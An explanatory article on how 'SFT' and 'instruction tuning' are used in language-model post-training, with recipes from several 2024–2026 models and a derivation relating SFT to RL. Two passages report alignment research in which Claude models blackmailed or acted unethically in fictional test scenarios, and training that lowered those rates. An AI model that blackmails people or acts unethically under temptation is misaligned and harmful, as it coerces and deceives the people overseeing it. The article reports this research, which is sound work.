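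The subset definition is the easiest to defend because it fits the literal meanings of the words and covers both the 2018 and the 2022 uses of SFT. But most people building assistants don't use the terms that way. Their SFT data nearly always consists of requests and responses, so for them the two terms refer to the same training. The claim that "SFT works better than instruction tuning" makes no sense in Lambert's usage, but in a translation paper it may mean that training on one task worked better than training on many.

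### "Instruct" and "-it"

"Instruction-tuned" can also cover more than supervised training. Huyen writes in *Post-Training* that some people use "instruction finetuning" for SFT alone, and others for SFT together with preference finetuning, the later training on human or AI judgements of which answers are better. She therefore avoids the term and uses "supervised finetuning", noting that some people call this step behavior cloning.

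Model names usually follow the wider use. Meta adds "Instruct" to the names of post-trained Llama 3 models, and Google adds "-it", for "instruction-tuned", to its Gemma models. In both families the label covers preference training or reinforcement learning as well as SFT. According to Huyen, Meta used direct preference optimization (DPO) for Llama 3. DPO trains on pairs of answers, raising the probability of the preferred one relative to the rejected one without a separate reward model. In *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey*, Lambert and Timbers (2026) describe the typical open recipe of 2024 as SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check. They name Llama 3 and Tülu 3, an open project, as examples.

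On OpenAI's API in 2021, "instruct" marked a model trained only on demonstrations, but by 2024 the word usually marked one that had been through several further kinds of training. Readers had credited RLHF with the behaviour of text-davinci-002, which had only had SFT, and the newer usage invites the opposite mistake. Someone who compares Llama 3 with its Instruct version and attributes the difference to "instruction tuning", meaning SFT, may be crediting SFT with the effects of DPO. To isolate the effect of SFT, they would need a copy of the model saved after that stage and before the next.

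## 2024 to 2026: SFT comes to mean any supervised stage

By 2026, developers used "SFT" for almost any stage of post-training in which a model learns to reproduce given text. They still used the same loss as InstructGPT, but models now wrote most of the target text, which often included long reasoning and calls to software tools. Datasets had grown from InstructGPT's 13,000 prompts to millions of examples. Developers ran SFT before reinforcement learning (RL), after it, or both.

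### Millions of examples, mostly written by models

*Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how a team at Amazon post-trained a public base model with 106 billion parameters. SFT was the first of eight stages, and the other seven used RL. The SFT data had 9.01 million examples and 44.5 billion tokens, of which 27.0 billion (about 3,000 per example) counted towards the loss. The team trained on all of the data three times.

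Many examples record an agent doing a task. If a user asks to move a flight, the record might contain reasoning, a command that looks up the booking, the result, more reasoning and a reply. The loss covers the reasoning, the command and the reply, but not the user's message or the lookup result, which the booking software wrote.

Counting examples gives a misleading picture of such a dataset. Maths and coding-agent records were so long that they made up 49.1% of the tokens in the loss, but only 18.8% of the examples. General tool use made up 39.6% of the examples and 14.2% of those tokens.

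Chang and colleagues took all the prompts and responses from 17 public datasets and paid for no new human annotation. They name nine datasets that contain text from particular models, including DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS. They also write that they used no "in-house distillation teacher", meaning no model of their own to generate answers. Other developers' models had already written many of the answers, though a reader could take the phrase to mean that people wrote them.

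Chang and colleagues insist that SFT does more than prepare a model for RL. On AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, their model scored 90.8 after SFT and 88.3 after all eight stages. On GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, its score rose from 68.2 after SFT to 75.6 after all eight stages. These scores don't show how much SFT added, because they compared the SFT model with another developer's finished version of the same base model, not with the base model itself.

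Nvidia's *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) also puts SFT first. Its competition mathematics data alone had about 4.4 million examples, 1.8 million of them with tool calls, and all the responses came from two DeepSeek models and GPT-OSS. Another 816,000 examples taught the model to write or check proofs.

*Deep Research* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a survey of systems that search for information and write reports, has two headings in its section on SFT. "Strong-to-weak distillation" covers data produced by a stronger model, and "iterative self-evolving" covers data produced by the model being trained. The section has no separate heading for human demonstrations.

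### "Supervised" without labels or instructions

"Supervised" once suggested that a person had labelled the data, but it now means only that the data supplies the target. Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, note that the SFT loss does not specify where targets come from. They could be people's answers, samples that passed an automatic check, solutions found by search, or a stronger model's outputs. Li and Liu conclude that comparing SFT with RL is ill-defined unless one specifies where the demonstrations came from. This seems right, since a model can learn far more from the same loss if a better method produced the targets.

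SFT doesn't need instructions either. Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and training software, introduced its SFT software with an example that trained a small model on the plain text of film reviews. In *Supervised Fine-tuning Trainer*, a question on the company's forum, a user asked where the "supervised" part was. The model learned only to predict the next token of each review, whereas GPT-1 had learned to label reviews. The user suspected that this was the same kind of training as pretraining, and the two are mathematically the same.

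Some researchers keep a separate name for training on documents. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) wanted to stop Anthropic's Claude models from taking harmful actions, such as blackmail, in fictional test scenarios. They used a language model to write stories about AIs behaving well and documents about Claude's constitution, which sets out how Claude should behave, and then trained on these texts. They called this "synthetic document fine-tuning (SDF)" and used "SFT" for a later stage on chat transcripts, some of which included tool use. In one experiment, training on a large set of these texts reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

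SDF, like SFT, trains a model to predict given text, so the broad definition of SFT would cover it. Kutasov and colleagues compared the two formats by rewriting each set of documents as chats, with a user asking about Claude's values and the assistant answering, and training separate models on each version. The models trained on documents remembered the facts better and made up fewer false ones, though the gap was less clear on open-ended questions. Anthropic also lists a post called "Model Spec Midtraining" on the same blog, so similar training on documents may have another name there.

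### Before RL, after it, or not at all

Defining SFT as the stage before RL fits Amazon's and Nvidia's recipes but not the models in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), from the Chinese company DeepSeek. One of them, R1-Zero, had no SFT. DeepSeek applied RL directly to its base model, rewarding it for correct answers and for putting the reasoning and the answer in the required format. The model's accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, but its answers were hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese.

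DeepSeek trained R1 in four stages to fix this:

1. A small SFT stage, the "cold start", on thousands of examples of readable reasoning.
2. RL, mostly on reasoning problems.
3. A second SFT stage on about 800,000 examples. DeepSeek sampled about 600,000 of these from the model after stage 2, keeping only correct solutions. The rest covered writing, factual questions and other general tasks.
4. A second round of RL, which also rewarded helpfulness and harmlessness.

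Even the cold start, the SFT stage before RL, depended on earlier RL. DeepSeek sampled solutions from R1-Zero, a model trained only with RL, kept the correct and readable ones, and had another model polish them. Annotators rewrote some of the reasoning in a conversational style to guide the polishing, and checked the results.

According to the paper's appendix, both SFT stages started from the original base model, so the second stage did not change the parameters trained in the first round of RL, even though it came later. That round of RL affected the final model through the solutions it helped to produce.

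Other projects repeat SFT several times. *CUA-Master* (2026) trains agents to operate a computer, using records of tasks that passed a check. Each round of SFT adds new records to the old ones and starts again from the same base checkpoint, with RL at the end. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (Raj, Pasunuti and colleagues, 2026) lists four successive SFT stages between further pretraining and RL, so "the SFT model" could refer to any of four checkpoints. Two of the stages are passes over the same dataset.

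Customers can also fine-tune a finished model. OpenAI and Google have both sold this service as "supervised fine-tuning". For example, a company might fine-tune a model on 2,000 replies it has sent to its own customers, so that the model learns the company's tone. The starting model has usually been through SFT and RL already, and this further SFT can weaken what it learned in those stages.

DeepSeek similarly fine-tuned an open model, Meta's Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, on the 800,000 examples used for R1's SFT. It called the Llama training "distillation", the usual word for training one model on another's outputs, and apparently called the resulting models "instruction-tuned versions".

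### The border with mid-training

The border between SFT and mid-training, a stage between pretraining and post-training, is also unclear. *OctoThinker* (2025) reports that the term "mid-training" first appeared in an OpenAI job description in mid-2024, and defines it as a stage that uses more data and computation than post-training but less than pretraining. *ReMiT* (2026) describes it as a stage in which pretraining switches to higher-quality data and the learning rate, which sets the size of each update, falls rapidly.

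Liu, Neubig and Xiong (2025), in *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions*, note that "midtraining" has no standard definition. They use it for any phase between pretraining and post-training, which typically mixes specialised data with general pretraining text. One of their experimental mixtures contained 5% instruction data from FLAN, which had very little effect. After later SFT on four different datasets, the largest model's loss was within 0.002 of its loss without the FLAN data.

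None of these definitions sharply separates SFT from mid-training. Rufus-Air's SFT had 27.0 billion tokens in the loss. Liu and colleagues used less data for mid-training, 3.5 billion tokens of FLAN and 12 billion of maths, though their models were much smaller. Including general text is a better sign of mid-training, but OpenAI also did this in the SFT that preceded InstructGPT's RL. In practice, people often use the developer's label.

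### When SFT and RL make the same update

FeedME was an early case of SFT on selected outputs, and DeepSeek used the same approach to produce most of the data for R1's second SFT stage. Sampling answers, scoring them and training on the best closely resembles RL, and in one special case the two methods make the same update.

Let π(y) be the probability that the model gives answer y to a certain prompt. The reward r(y) is 1 if a checker accepts the answer and 0 if not. The expected reward is J = Σ π(y)·r(y), which is just the chance of an accepted answer. RL adjusts the parameters along the gradient ∇J, the direction that raises J fastest. Since ∇π(y) = π(y)·∇log π(y),

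∇J = Σ π(y)·r(y)·∇log π(y).

This is an average over the model's own answers, so sampling can estimate it. If the checker accepts K of N sampled answers, then

RL update = (1/N) · Σ ∇log π(y), summed over the accepted answers

SFT update = (1/K) · Σ ∇log π(y), summed over the same answers.

The RL update is K/N times the SFT update. Suppose the model gives four answers to a maths problem, and A and C are correct. The table shows how much weight each answer's gradient receives:

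| Answer | Correct? | RL with rewards 1 and 0 | SFT on correct answers | RL with rewards relative to the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| B | No | 0 | 0 | −1/4 |
| C | Yes | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| D | No | 0 | 0 | −1/4 |

With rewards of 1 and 0, RL moves the parameters in the same direction as SFT but half as far. Doubling RL's learning rate would make one step of plain gradient descent the same in both. With many prompts, the steps match only if the developer also keeps every correct answer. If the developer keeps only one per prompt, SFT gives hard problems more weight than RL does.

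The SFT and RL gradients stop matching once the model has changed since it generated the samples. Suppose the model gave answer A a probability of 10% when it generated it, and training has since raised this to 30%. To estimate the current RL gradient from the old sample, we have to multiply A's contribution by 0.3/0.1 = 3, a correction called importance weighting. SFT doesn't apply this correction. It usually makes many updates on a fixed dataset, often over several epochs, so it departs from RL soon after the first step.

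SFT on another model's samples doesn't match RL, even at the start of training. RL on a model's own samples can't reinforce an answer that the model never gives, but SFT can teach it that answer directly. *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) builds on *On the Generalization of SFT* (2025) to express SFT on outside demonstrations as RL. The reward is 1/π(y) if the model's answer exactly matches the demonstration y, where π(y) is the probability the model gives to y, and 0 otherwise. A demonstration with a probability of 50% gets a reward of 2, and one with a probability of 1% gets 100. *On the Generalization of SFT* proposes to reduce this imbalance by multiplying each token's loss by the model's probability for that token.

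Jiang and colleagues conclude that SFT is a special case of RL. The algebra is correct, but the "reward" depends on how low a probability the model assigns to the demonstration, not on any separate judgement of quality, so SFT is RL in a rather weak sense.

The third difference is that RL can use negative rewards. If wrong answers earn −1, RL lowers their probability, while SFT on the correct answers doesn't use the wrong ones. Wrong answers can score below zero even when the checker gives only 1 or 0. The RL method behind DeepSeek-R1 subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. In the example, the average and standard deviation are both 0.5, so correct answers score +1 and wrong ones −1. The last column of the table shows the result, leaving out the method's other terms.

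*Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) explains the trade-off. Training against wrong answers from old samples can ruin a model, because the objective keeps improving as the probability of those answers falls towards zero. Dropping the wrong answers avoids this, but it also keeps the model closer to the one that produced the data, so the model improves less before it needs new samples.

### Is SFT on curated data RL?

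Qin and Springenberg (2025), in *Supervised Fine Tuning on Curated Data is Reinforcement Learning*, make the case for treating the two as one. They show that SFT on selected data maximises a lower bound on the RL objective, meaning a quantity that can never exceed it. *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) gives a short derivation. Let u be an answer's current probability divided by its probability under the model that wrote it. The RL objective is then the average of u·r over the stored answers. Since u is always at least 1 + log u,

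average of u·r ≥ average of (1 + log u)·r.

The only part of the right-hand side that changes during training is the log-probability of the accepted answers, which is what SFT maximises.

At the start of training, u is 1 and the two sides are equal. If an answer becomes three times as likely, its terms are 3 and about 2.1. If it becomes a tenth as likely, they are 0.1 and about −1.3. *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) likewise notes that the bound gets looser as the model moves away from the one that produced the data. Qin and Springenberg added importance weights to bring SFT closer to RL, and this version scored 66.7% on AIME 2024.

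The result helps explain why SFT on selected outputs works well, but the title overstates it. Raising a lower bound does not necessarily maximise the objective, and Qin and Springenberg's own method improves on ordinary SFT by narrowing the gap between the two. *Agent Q* (2024) also reports that methods of this kind tend to do worse than standard RL, particularly on reasoning. It calls them "reinforced fine-tuning", while Jiang and colleagues use "rejection fine-tuning", and both shorten the name to RFT.

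### Whose outputs, and when "behavior cloning" still fits

Two surveys from 2026 instead separate SFT from RL by the source of the training text. Jiang and colleagues write that SFT uses pairs annotated by experts, while RL uses the model's own generations. But they also describe a shift towards data generated by open models, so their "experts" must include models.

*Large Language Model Post-Training* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes on-policy from off-policy training more precisely. On-policy training uses text sampled from the model in its current state. ("Policy" is the RL term for the model that is learning to act.) Off-policy training uses any other text, including the same model's older outputs. This fits the calculation above, where the match held only for fresh samples. SFT on a fixed dataset is off-policy, even if the model wrote the data before training began.

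The distinction doesn't separate SFT from every other method, though. DPO is usually off-policy too, because its pairs of answers are stored in advance. During its RL stages, Nemotron-Cascade 2 uses "on-policy distillation", in which the model writes the text and a stronger teacher provides the training signal.

An experiment in *Teaching Claude Why* suggests that SFT doesn't always benefit from being close to RL. Kutasov and colleagues had a model respond to scenarios that tempted it to act unethically, and kept about 10,000 transcripts in which it resisted. SFT on these transcripts reduced harmful behavior in similar tests only from 22% to 15%. They then added instructions that encouraged the model to reason about its values as it responded, and removed those instructions before training. The best version reduced the rate to about 3%. Removing the instructions made the data off-policy,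 since the model would not have written the same responses without them.

The term "behavior cloning" fits best when the demonstrator and the learner are different. Amazon's model learned from DeepSeek-R1's recorded reasoning, much as an autopilot once learned from a pilot's logs, and it could be brittle for the same reason as the autopilot.

The term fits less well when a model trains on a selection of its own answers, because the model is copying itself and the new information comes from whoever or whatever selected the answers. Qin and Springenberg still use the term for SFT on curated data in general. The term hardly fits training on documents about Claude's constitution, which describe how an assistant should behave but contain no record of one acting.
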